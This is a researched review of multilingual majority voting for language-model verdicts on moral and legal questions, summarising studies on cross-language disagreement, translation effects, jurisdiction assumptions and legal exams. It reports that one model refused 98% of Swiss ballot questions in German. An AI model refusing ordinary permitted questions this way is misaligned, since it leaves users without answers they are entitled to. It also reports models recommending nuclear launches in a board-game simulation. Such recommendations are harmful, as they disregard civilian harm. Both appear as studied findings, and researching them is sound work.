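Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, developed a way to stop a majority vote early when all the lines of reasoning run at once. A model worked on competition mathematics problems along 512 lines. Every 2,048 tokens, the system interrupted the lines to read their current answers and estimated how likely each was to change. It stopped only when the leading answer was far enough ahead to survive the likely changes, counting each switch from the leading answer to the runner-up as cutting the lead by two. In tests with three models, this used 25% to 47% fewer tokens than an ordinary majority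 vote, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Stopping because the leading answer looks stable is riskier. On one problem, 89% of the lines gave the wrong answer at first, and the right one overtook it only later. Chen and colleagues report that a rule that stopped once the lines seemed to agree cut one model's accuracy on a set of such problems from 70% to 35%.

Other rules wait for complete answers but may change the result. *BARS* (2026) describes one that stops when the last few answers are the same. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each answer. On average over five reasoning tests, this method needed 6.7 calls instead of 16, and its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the full vote's.

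### Asking in two languages first

The system could also ask in two languages, accept the verdict if they agree, and ask in the other three only if they don't. If the two disagree on a share d of questions, the expected number of answers is

E = 2 + 3d

If the two languages disagree on 20% of questions, the scheme averages 2.6 answers per question instead of five. In the worked example, starting with English and Chinese would cost $24.34 per 1,000 questions, less than the cost of five English answers per question. The scheme always needs at least two answers. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that going from five samples to two cuts the cost by at most a factor of 2.5, while skipping the vote saves its whole cost.

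Two matching verdicts don't settle a five-language vote, because the other three languages could all give the opposite verdict. In the daughter's case, the full vote gives "wrong", and so does stopping after Chinese and Hindi, but stopping after English and Spanish gives "acceptable". Whoever picks the first two languages can therefore decide the result. In a three-language vote, two matching verdicts are already a majority, so asking in the third language only when the first two disagree always gives the same verdict as the full vote. This takes an average of 2 + d answers, where d is the share of questions on which the first two languages disagree.

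The closest test of the two-language scheme used two forms of reasoning instead of two languages. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), a model solved each problem once in prose and once by writing a program, and drew more samples if the answers differed. The first two answers agreed on 78.6% of problems, and the method used 9.3 times fewer samples than a full vote. When the first two agreed, the full vote almost never corrected the answer.

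Those problems mostly had numerical answers, and agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when there are only two labels. If the answers in two languages are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 58% of questions, and the shared answer is right in only 84% of those cases.

A cheaper variant starts with the user's language alone. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, added an English version of the question only when the model's internal signals suggested that its answer was unreliable. On reading questions in Urdu and Yoruba, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 46.0% to 71.1%, but using the English version every time scored 85.4%. The cost figures leave out translation because the test already included English versions. On a moral question, the final verdict would again depend on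 the user's language whenever the signals suggested that the model's first answer was reliable.

### How many languages, and which

A vote needs at least three languages for a majority to overrule any one of them. In the worked example, using English, Spanish and Chinese would cost $27.97 per 1,000 questions, and skipping the third language when the first two agree would lower that. Larger sets of languages brought only small gains on MGSM and made Qwen2.5-72B's vote less accurate on Gao and colleagues' science questions.

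Price is a poor reason to choose between most languages. In the worked example, Swahili costs only 15% more than Spanish, so the model's accuracy in each language should matter more, as should whether its mistakes there differ from those in the other languages. Amharic is an exception, because at OpenAI's ratio adding it would cost $59.89 per 1,000 questions, more than the whole five-language vote. Leaving it out might be sensible for arithmetic, but on a moral question that would exclude a language because of how a tokenizer splits its words.

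If the system might stop before the result is certain, its verdicts will be stable only if it uses the same languages in the same order every time. The evidence for choosing languages separately for each question, and for stopping on early agreement, comes from mathematics, numerical reasoning, reading and general knowledge. For moral and legal questions, the safest way to use fewer languages is to stop once the remaining votes can't change the result.

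## Measured differences between languages on moral questions

No published experiment appears to have scored a multilingual vote on moral questions, but several studies have asked models the same moral questions in different languages. Their results show how much disagreement a vote would have to resolve. The cause of the disagreement matters as much as its size, because a vote can correct scattered mistakes, such as misreading one story in Hindi and another in Spanish, but not a tendency to excuse people too readily in most of the languages.

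### Tests with reference answers

Farid and colleagues wrote each prompt in the language they were testing and told the models to reason step by step. On questions that originated in English, the 13 models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish verdicts 18% of the time, from their Russian verdicts 20%, and from their Chinese verdicts 21%.

Some of these differences look like plain mistakes. In one question, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking, and the task is to judge whether that excuse is reasonable. One model accepted the excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, rejected it in Arabic, and gave no readable verdict in Hindi. Its Arabic explanation was that the trainer could no longer train people effectively, so continuing with her was pointless. That is a reason to accept the excuse, and a majority vote would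 have corrected the Arabic verdict by four to one.

Other differences are too large for that explanation. UniMoral, one of the four test collections, has stories and reference answers from native speakers of each language. Farid and colleagues scored the models with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and generally rises as more verdicts match the reference answers. The models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If each of two actions were right half the time, always choosing the same one would score 0.33, so the Hindi verdicts were about as useful as a fixed answer. Adding such a language to a vote does little except create ties or shift the result one way.

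Farid and colleagues argue that translation can't explain the English lead on UniMoral, because nobody translated the stories. But if the stories differ between languages, the Hindi ones may be harder. Some models were also tested in languages they weren't built for, since Mistral-7B and OLMo-2 are mainly English models. Qwen3.5 improved most in Arabic and Hindi as it grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, but the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in those two languages than some smaller ones in its family.

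*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* tested five older models on 2,170 scenarios in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. On single-sentence questions with two possible verdicts, GPT-4 scored 96.5% in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese, while GPT-3.5 scored 86.5% in English and 67.3% in Vietnamese. The gap was smaller on paragraph-length stories, where GPT-4 scored 84.8% in English and 80.6% in Vietnamese. The researchers removed scenarios with conflicting or ambiguous moral content, so the test leaves out questions like the one about the daughter's lie.

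### The range a vote could reach

These accuracies give only a range for a five-language vote on the single-sentence questions, because the vote's score depends on how often several languages are wrong on the same question. GPT-4's five scores imply a total of 46.7 wrong verdicts per 100 questions. In the worst case, these would fall three to a question, so the majority would be wrong on 15.6 questions and the vote would score 84.4%. In the best case, no question would have more than two wrong verdicts, and the vote would score 100%.

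The table gives the same calculation for three models. Only the English column comes from the paper.

| Model | English alone | Lowest possible vote | Nested mistakes | Independent mistakes | Highest possible vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.5% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 72.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.5% | 61.0% | 75.6% | 91.6% | 100% |

Mistakes are nested if a model that gets a question wrong in one language also gets it wrong in every language where it is less accurate. The majority vote is then exactly as accurate as the model's third-best language, and much less accurate than its English answers. If mistakes are independent across languages, the vote is more accurate than the English answers for all three models.

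Real mistakes probably fall between these two cases, because some questions are hard in every language. For GPT-4, the vote's accuracy would then be between 90.3% and 99.4%, with English near the middle of that range. The vote would beat English only if three or more languages were wrong together on fewer than 3.5% of questions, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

### Questions without reference answers

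On many moral questions, the language of the question makes no difference to a model's answer. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave more than thirty models multiple-choice questions from a European survey of values, using human translations in eight languages. They also varied the order of the options and the symbols that labelled them. Larger models trained to follow instructions were more consistent. Some questions got the same answer from every model in every language, while answers to others varied. All the consistent instruction-trained models gave language-specific answers, but only on certain questions. A vote across languages would therefore matter mainly on a minority of questions, and studies that report only an average difference don't show which ones.

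Whether it is acceptable to pay an official informally for a permit may depend on whether the permit office works. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) hypothesized that a language carries traces of how well institutions work where people speak it, and that models pick these up in training. Six models rated actions from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) in nine languages, including Danish, Japanese, Hindi and Bengali.

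Fifteen of the stories left it unclear whether the institutions were working. For each one, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and took the standard deviation of the nine averages. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points, so even on the most divisive story a typical language was only about a third of a point from the mean. (Pooling six models may hide larger differences within one of them.)

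Even small differences in ratings between languages can split a vote. If a rating above 3 counts as "acceptable", averages of 2.9 in Hindi and 3.1 in Danish produce opposite verdicts. Averaging the ratings across languages before converting them to a label would avoid treating a near-tie as a disagreement.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. Hindi was generally the most permissive language, and on stories about officials who extort money the models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. But across all nine languages, differences in ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with differences in the quality of institutions, which could easily be chance. Powdthavee decided to leave out Chinese after seeing the results, which raised the correlation to 0.52. The main planned comparison, between stories in which an institution had clearly failed and stories in which this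 was unclear, was also not statistically significant. If the hypothesis were right, the languages chosen for a vote would partly determine how lenient the result was on bribery.

### When the cautious language is in the minority

The largest differences come from a simulated decision about nuclear weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the opponent and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt contains no moral vocabulary and doesn't mention civilians. Each model answered 30 times per language in each of three situations, with Alpha losing, level or already winning.

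The table shows how often some of the models chose to launch.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, already winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

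Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language, so a vote would almost never stop them. If a system asked Claude Sonnet once in each of the four languages in the level situation, and launched when at least three answers favoured launching, it would launch 84% of the time at these rates. The vote would overrule the answer in Japanese, the only language in which Sonnet usually chose not to launch. When Alpha was already winning, a vote would nearly always stop Sonnet from launching, because it tended not to launch in most of the languages.

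A majority vote doesn't favour caution. A cautious system would need a different rule, such as requiring every language to agree before it recommends a launch. Under that rule, Sonnet would launch about 14% of the time in the level situation.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

To separate the effects of the two languages, Li and colleagues combined English and Chinese stories with instructions to reason in English or Chinese.

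In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has been with for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and supported them when it reasoned in Chinese, whether the story was in English or Chinese. It gave more weight to equality when reasoning in English and to loyalty when reasoning in Chinese.

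If the model reasoned in English about both versions, it would condemn the parents both times, and a vote would count the same reasoning twice.

Li and colleagues tested nine models in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language, using 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they acted wrongly and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test. On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of people a model blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, about twice the 3.5-point shift from changing the story's language. That ratio is only approximate. Applying the paper's formula to the rates in its appendix gives shifts of 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit posts, a ratio of 1.6. For the Chinese dilemmas, it gives 6.2 and 2.0 points, a ratio of 3.0.

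On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the story's language (0.8 to 1.2 times as many for each of the nine models). On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed more verdicts for most models. The reversals caused by the story's language must therefore have cancelled out more, with some people newly blamed and others newly excused. These reversals resemble noise, which a vote can reduce. Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts more consistently in one direction, and a vote removes that shift only if other languages lean the opposite way.

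We can also use the published figures to estimate roughly how many of each model's verdicts change in each direction. If 17.4% of a model's verdicts change between English and Chinese, and the share of people it blames falls by 12.1 points, then about 14.8% of verdicts change from blame to excuse and 2.7% change the other way. The last column below comes from this calculation.

| Model, on the Reddit posts | People blamed, English | People blamed, Chinese | Verdicts that changed | Share of changes towards excusing |
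|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie-4.5-21B | 54.9% | 30.9% | 36.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 31.3% | 17.4% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 15.6% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 32.2% | 34.2% | 17.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.5% | 61.0% | 16.8% | 22% |

DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Gemini changed a similar share of their verdicts between languages. Claude's and o4-mini's changes were almost evenly split between harsher and more lenient, as random variation would be. DeepSeek became more lenient in Chinese and Gemini became harsher, so no single adjustment for Chinese would suit every model. Gemini and o4-mini also failed to reason in Chinese when told to, so their figures mostly reflect the effect of the story's language.

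Most of the models' moral priorities seem to have stayed the same in both languages, while the harshness of their verdicts changed. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as care, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. The rankings of these considerations had an average correlation of 0.88 between conditions. If only the harshness changes, a team could correct it by adjusting the threshold for blame in each language, which may work better than taking a majority vote across lenient and harsh languages.

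Farid and colleagues found one larger change in reasoning when they had a second model label the ethical theories in Qwen3.5-27B's explanations. Reasoning from consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was. In the daughter's case, reasoning from the lie's effects on a dying man may well lead to "acceptable", while reasoning from a duty of honesty may lead to "wrong". If the model reasons from consequences in four of five languages, a majority vote would usually discard the verdict based on duty. That improves the answer only if reasoning from consequences is right about the lie, which a vote can't establish.

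In Touchent's simulation, the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. With Alpha already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when both were English. Switching only the reasoning to Japanese lowered that to 37%, while switching only the prompt lowered it to 80%, a drop that could be due to chance. With both in Japanese, it launched in 7% of runs.

Instructions to reason in a particular language may also lead a model to play a character. Li and colleagues told models, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." In one of their examples, a couple ask relatives who are staying with them to stop showering together. The Chinese explanation supported the request partly on the grounds that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture", although nothing in the story indicates that the family is Chinese. Asking models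 to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect of language without removing it. Anyone running a vote could at least state where the story takes place, so that the model doesn't infer it from the language.

### Changes made by translation

Translation can change a verdict by changing the facts. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 translate the Reddit posts into natural, colloquial Chinese with some cultural adaptation. In one post, a woman complains that her sister-in-law lives at home while the mother-in-law pays many of her bills. The Chinese version adds that the sister-in-law is about sixty. Another post says the writer bought a house four years ago, and the Chinese version adds that this was before a marriage. Either detail could affect who seems to be at fault.

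Two bilingual reviewers judged that a random sample of the translations kept the meaning and moral framing. When Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate, the reasoning language still had about twice the effect of the story's language. The average drop in blame from English to Chinese shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, though that change could be due to chance. So translation probably doesn't explain the effect of the reasoning language, but it may explain part of the overall gap.

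Farid and colleagues also concluded that translation wasn't the main cause of the differences they found. They plotted small samples of the stories using a program that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and translations of the same story clustered together. This test would catch a garbled translation, but adding a character's age or softening a verb would barely change a story's position.

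An accurately translated story may still not fit the culture of the people who speak the new language. *MET* (2026) criticises multilingual moral tests for translating culturally specific items without adapting them, and introduces a test called MCLASH to address this. But adapting a story to each culture would defeat the purpose of a vote, because the model would be judging a different story in each language.

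Majority voting can correct translation errors if they are unrelated. In a vote across five languages, for example, one translation might add a sister-in-law's age while the other four leave it out. Voting doesn't help if every version comes from the same faulty English text, or if the translator makes the same choice each time.

### A shared readiness to say "no"

Models also tend towards particular answers largely regardless of the story. Huang and colleagues asked each question in opposite wordings, such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?". A model without this tendency would condemn an act equally often under both wordings, but all eight models leaned towards "no" in all six languages.

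They measured the lean as

b = (q₁ − q₂) / 2

where q₁ is the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and q₂ is the same share when the question is "Was it right?". The average was −0.11. Suppose a model condemns the daughter's lie half the time when both wordings are averaged. With a lean of that size, it would condemn her 39% of the time when asked whether she was wrong and 61% of the time when asked whether she was right.

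Majority voting across languages worsens the effect of the wording. If the answers in five languages are independent, and each condemns her 39% of the time with one wording and 61% with the opposite wording, the majority condemns her 30% of the time with the first wording and 70% with the second. The gap grows from 22 points to 40 because the answers in every language lean the same way, and voting amplifies any lean they share.

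Asking both questions in every language and averaging the answers removes the lean but takes twice as many queries. Correcting for language alone would be less reliable, because the size of the lean depended mostly on the combination of model and language.

Some biases remain when labelled options replace yes and no. When the models chose between two written propositions, they slightly favoured the second one listed and the one that repeated the word in the question. Reversing the order of the options corrects only the first bias, so the system would still need to pose each question once with each word.

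### Rewording the question in one language

A model can also change its moral verdict when the language stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 English dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and altered the text in several ways.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, asked again | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
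| Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |

The small edits therefore had about as much effect as asking again. Retelling a post in the third person, or as a first-person dilemma without the forum's usual phrases, had a much larger effect. On a sample balanced across verdicts, prompts whose instructions differed in details such as whether the explanation came first produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases.

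The models Li and colleagues tested changed 13% to 37% of their verdicts between English and Chinese. These figures aren't strictly comparable with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five labels, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Even so, switching between English and Chinese seems to change more verdicts than light editing does, and about as many as retelling the story from another point of view.

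This affects the choice of a same-budget baseline. A model would probably give nearly the same verdict on five lightly edited English versions of the daughter's story, which would make a multilingual vote look more varied. Its verdicts on five English versions told by different people, such as the daughter, her brother and a nurse, might vary as much as its verdicts on five translations, without the need to translate or the weaker performance in some languages. Nobody appears to have compared changing the narrator with changing the language on moral questions.

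Adding one instruction can also affect a model's decisions more than changing the language does. In Touchent's simulation, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs when Alpha was already winning. The rate rose to 93% after Touchent added a sentence telling it to write all its analysis in English.

### When every voter leans the same way

The study closest to a scored vote across languages on moral questions used several models instead. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, compared five models and their majority vote with the forum's verdicts on the 847 Reddit posts. The table shows how often each agreed with the forum. The last column combines the paper's figures for the 454 people the forum blamed and the 393 it excused.

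| Judge | People the forum blamed | People the forum excused | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 87.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% | 68.7% |
| Majority of the five | 60.8% | 87.5% | 73.2% |

The majority vote agreed with the forum less often than either of the two best models did, partly because 34 tied posts count here as disagreements. Without those posts, the majority vote scores 76.3%, still slightly lower than the best models' scores on the full set.

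Every model, like the majority vote, was more likely to excuse someone the forum blamed than to blame someone the forum excused. Leaving out ties, the majority vote excused 36.0% of the people the forum blamed and blamed 9.9% of those the forum excused. It agreed with the forum more often than the average model did about people the forum excused, but hardly more often about people the forum blamed. The forum's users aren't a representative sample of any population, but the same thing would happen with any reference group stricter than most of the voters.

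Voting across one model's languages would probably correct a shared bias even less than voting across models. Huang and colleagues found that the share of replies condemning each act differed by 0.10 on average between two languages of the same model, and by 0.15 between two models in the same language. They then subtracted what the models had in common in each language, which left each model's differences from the rest. In 39 of 48 cases, a model's differences in one language were closest to its own differences in another language, compared with about five cases expected by chance.

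If a model judges broken promises unusually leniently in English, it will often do the same in Hindi, and a vote between the two will keep that tendency. Adding a language can also strengthen a tendency. On posts where the forum had assigned blame, DeepSeek and Qwen blamed people much less often in Chinese than in English, so adding a Chinese vote would have moved their verdicts further from the forum's.

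## Measured differences between languages on legal questions

No one appears to have published a score for a multilingual vote on legal questions alone. Fu and Lu tried such a vote on MMLU-ProX, among other tests. MMLU-ProX includes law questions, but they reported only an overall score for it. Other researchers have compared a model's accuracy on legal questions in different languages, or taken votes over several models or repeated runs.

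Bar exams and law-school exams have answer keys, which should make majority voting easier to test on legal questions than on moral ones. But each answer key is valid in only one jurisdiction, and the language of a question can lead a model to assume the wrong one.

### Whose law the model applies

Suppose a tenant in Zurich asks in German whether she has to leave her flat when her two-year lease ends. The landlord gave no reason for the two-year limit. Germany, Austria and Switzerland all have tenancy law in German, but their rules for an ordinary rented flat differ.

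| Law | Does the lease end after two years? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | Under section 575 of the Civil Code, the landlord needs one of a few listed reasons and must state it in writing at the start. |
| Austria | No | Section 29 of the Tenancy Act requires a fixed term of at least three years. |
| Switzerland | Yes | Under articles 255 and 266 of the Code of Obligations, a fixed term needs no reason and the lease ends without notice, though the tenant can ask for an extension. |

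If a tenant in Zurich asks in German whether she can stay in her home, an answer based on German law will be that she can, which is wrong under Swiss law. Asking in four more languages could make this worse, because the French answer might be based on French law and the English one on the law of a US state. All five answers could be correct for the countries whose laws they follow, and the majority would then reflect the law in most of those countries rather than the Swiss law that applies to her.

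If every prompt says that Swiss law applies, all five verdicts answer the same question. A verdict that differs from the others is then probably a mistake, or a sign that the law is unclear, and outvoting it makes sense.

The language of a question can change which country's rules a model assumes, at least in English and Chinese. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used US rules. Of the answers to Chinese prompts, 53.3% used China's rules and only 2.4% used US rules. Most of the rest were too general to belong to any country.

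A vote needs one verdict from each language, so the closest test of it is the one that instructed the models to give a single answer. That instruction had a large effect in English. Without it, only about 24% of the English answers relied on US rules alone, because the models often compared several countries or spoke in general terms. Reducing each answer to a label would discard those comparisons and caveats. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask users where they are when the question doesn't say.

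### What changes when the prompt names the law

If a question names the jurisdiction, voting across languages may have little effect on the answer. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, wrote 385 sets of facts not tied to any country and worked out the legal result of each under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent before or after the purchase.

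| Model | One named jurisdiction | Matching results to all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% |

When one jurisdiction is named, no vote could raise any of these models' scores by more than 2.2 points. The scores are probably inflated because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other leading models had agreed on its answer. Questions that divide models, on which a vote might matter most, were therefore unlikely to be included.

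The second column shows how accurately the models matched each result to the right legal system when they had to handle all three at once. Each prompt in a vote should therefore specify one governing law, rather than list the possible countries and rely on the model to keep their laws separate.

A model may also be much more accurate about one jurisdiction's law than another's, whichever language the user writes in. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models with English and Arabic questions about the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart. GPT-OSS was right 91% of the time about the European law and 32% about the Saudi one. Its accuracy was 55% in English and 64% in Arabic. Gemini was more accurate in English, at 76% compared with 65% in Arabic, but the margins of error for the two languages overlapped substantially.

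All three models in that study often invented citations to the Saudi law, even when the question was in English. If a model hasn't learned the relevant statute in any language, its answers in all five languages are guesses that lack the same information. Giving it the text of the statute would probably help more than voting.

### Exams in English and German

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,537 questions based on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, some in English and some in German. Models generally scored higher on the English ones. On a set of 385 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.2% correctly in English and 64.9% in German when each question had four options. With 32 options, it scored 49.6% in English and 27.6% in German.

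These gaps can't be attributed to language, because the English and German questions come from different exams and aren't translations of each other. Models also did worse on Swiss law than on international law, and an exam's language may correlate with its subject. Fan and colleagues avoided translating the questions because doing so can change a legal text's meaning. That was sensible for an exam, but the two sets can't be used to score a vote, which requires an answer to the same question in each language.

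The results show that having few answer options can hide much of a gap in performance. Gemini's gap between the two sets grew from 10 points to 22 when the right answer was listed with 31 wrong ones. A question with two possible verdicts is even easier to guess than one with four options, so similar scores in two languages are weak evidence that the model understands the law equally well in both.

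*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) used part of the same exam collection. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 48% on the English multiple-choice questions and 40% on the German ones. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 74% and 51%. The gap between the languages nearly tripled, so models can improve overall without their scores becoming more equal across languages.

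English wasn't always the most accurate language in tests where Gemini 1.5 Flash classified 300 clauses per language from online terms of service as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. The basic prompt only asked for a label, while the most assertive one told the model to judge the effect on users' rights and not to hesitate to give a strong classification.

| Prompt | English | German | Italian | Polish |
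|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44% | 45% | 43% | 52% |
| Most assertive | 66% | 63% | 61% | 65% |

With the basic prompt, Polish was well ahead and would have earned the most weight in a weighted vote. With the assertive prompt, it was one point behind English. Switching to the assertive prompt raised accuracy by 13 to 22 points, more than any difference between languages. In many of its mistakes under the basic prompt, the model rated a clause as less unfair than it was, and if the languages share that tendency, voting would not correct it. Rewriting the prompt looks like a better first step than adding languages.

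Ioannou and colleagues also concluded that English was generally steadier than other languages. They compared repeated runs on XNLI, a non-legal test of whether one sentence follows from another. One exception was the small model LLaMA 3.2 3B, which was more consistent in Thai than in English by one measure, the gap between its most common and second most common answers. But it was right only 34% of the time in Thai, about as often as random guessing among three labels, because it kept returning the same one. In a vote that pools repeated answers, the Thai answers would have carried a lot of weight while adding almost no information.

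### Japanese bar questions in two languages

*GPTs and Language Barrier* (Nguyen, Yamada and Satoh, 2024) allows a better comparison because it uses the same questions in both languages. Its 429 questions are derived from five years of the Japanese bar exam, with English translations by legal experts. For each question, the model is given the relevant articles of law and a statement, and must decide whether the statement follows from the articles. The answer is yes or no, like the verdicts that a majority vote across languages would count.

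The researchers tried every combination of Japanese and English for the articles and the statement. The table pools the five years.

| Articles | Statement | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| English | English | 80.0% | 66.0% |
| Japanese | English | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| English | Japanese | 77.4% | 65.3% |

GPT-4 was most accurate with the all-Japanese version in four of the five years. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the English translations may have lost some of the original's nuances, but GPT-4's lead in Japanese over English was nine questions out of 429, which could be luck. GPT-3.5 did better in English overall, so the original language of a law isn't always the best one to ask in.

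Mixing languages within a prompt lowered GPT-4's score by about three to five points. A system that quotes a Japanese statute in the original but translates the tenant's question into Hindi or Swahili might lose a similar amount. Translating the statute as well avoids the mixture, but every verdict then depends on that translation.

Checking machine translations of legal questions with another model isn't reliable. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) uses 199 Bangla questions from the Bangladesh bar exam, along with machine translations into English. To test whether two model judges could spot bad translations, the researchers planted 16 clear errors by swapping answer options, and the weaker judge found three of them.

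These models are old, but the design is right for testing a majority vote. If researchers had a third language and the verdict on each question, they could score the majority verdict against the exam's answer key.

### A vote over models on the same kind of question

The strongest evidence for voting on legal questions comes from COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing that supplied the Japanese questions above. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes an entry with nine voters, each of which paired one of six models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families with a Japanese instruction. The instructions varied. For example, one asked only for a label, while another told the model to name the issue, state the rule, apply it and conclude.

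A plain majority of the nine votes got 77 of the 82 questions right. In a second version, three models reconsidered the question whenever the first vote was decided by a margin of one or less, and their conclusions supplied two of the nine final votes. This version got 79 right, as did the team's main entry, which took a majority over three groups of voters and won the competition. One voter in one of those groups had an English prompt. Otherwise the voters differed only in model and prompt, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of changing the language.

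The two extra correct answers could be luck, but the gain from voting was larger. On 258 questions from earlier exams, the best single voter scored 84.9% and the nine-way majority scored 91.9%. The team chose the nine voters by searching for the best combination on those same questions, so the 91.9% is somewhat inflated. The best vote using one model with three different prompts scored 87.2%.

Alshehri and colleagues attribute the difference to variety among the voters. Voters from different model families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for voters from the same family. A multilingual vote uses one model throughout, so its gain may be closer to the smaller gain from same-family voters, unless changing the language makes the model's mistakes vary more than changing the prompt does.

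Plain counting also beat five methods that learned from data how to combine the votes. Those methods scored between 85.3% and 90.3%, which the team attributed to the small number of training questions. An organisation that wants to weight languages by their accuracy on legal questions would also be short of training questions, probably more so, because it needs ones with known answers in each language and under the relevant law.

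The same nine voters did less well when the system had to find the relevant articles itself. They got 71 of 82 right, while the best single model got 75. The search returned some irrelevant articles, which misled the weaker models, and those models outvoted the stronger ones. Languages in which a model answers less accurately could likewise outvote those in which it answers more accurately. On one question in the main contest, all nine voters confused "all" with "any" and gave the same wrong answer, so no voting rule could have corrected it.

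### Swiss votes in four languages

The closest thing to a trial of a multilingual vote on proposed laws is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, for which Joel Barmettler gave nine models the proposals from 48 Swiss federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, on subjects such as taxes, health care and immigration. The models read the government's short summary of each proposal in German, French, Italian or Romansh and answered yes or no. The government had published all four versions, so the models didn't have to translate anything, but the title and date of each vote were always in German.

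These questions ask what the law should be, so they have no answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of them in German, and Barmettler left that model out of the main analysis. The table shows the other eight models. Its second column gives the number of proposals on which each model's answers differed between languages, not counting refusals.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Proposals with different answers | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
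|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 1 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 3 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 8 | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 8 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 9 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 11 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 20 | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
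| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 24 | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

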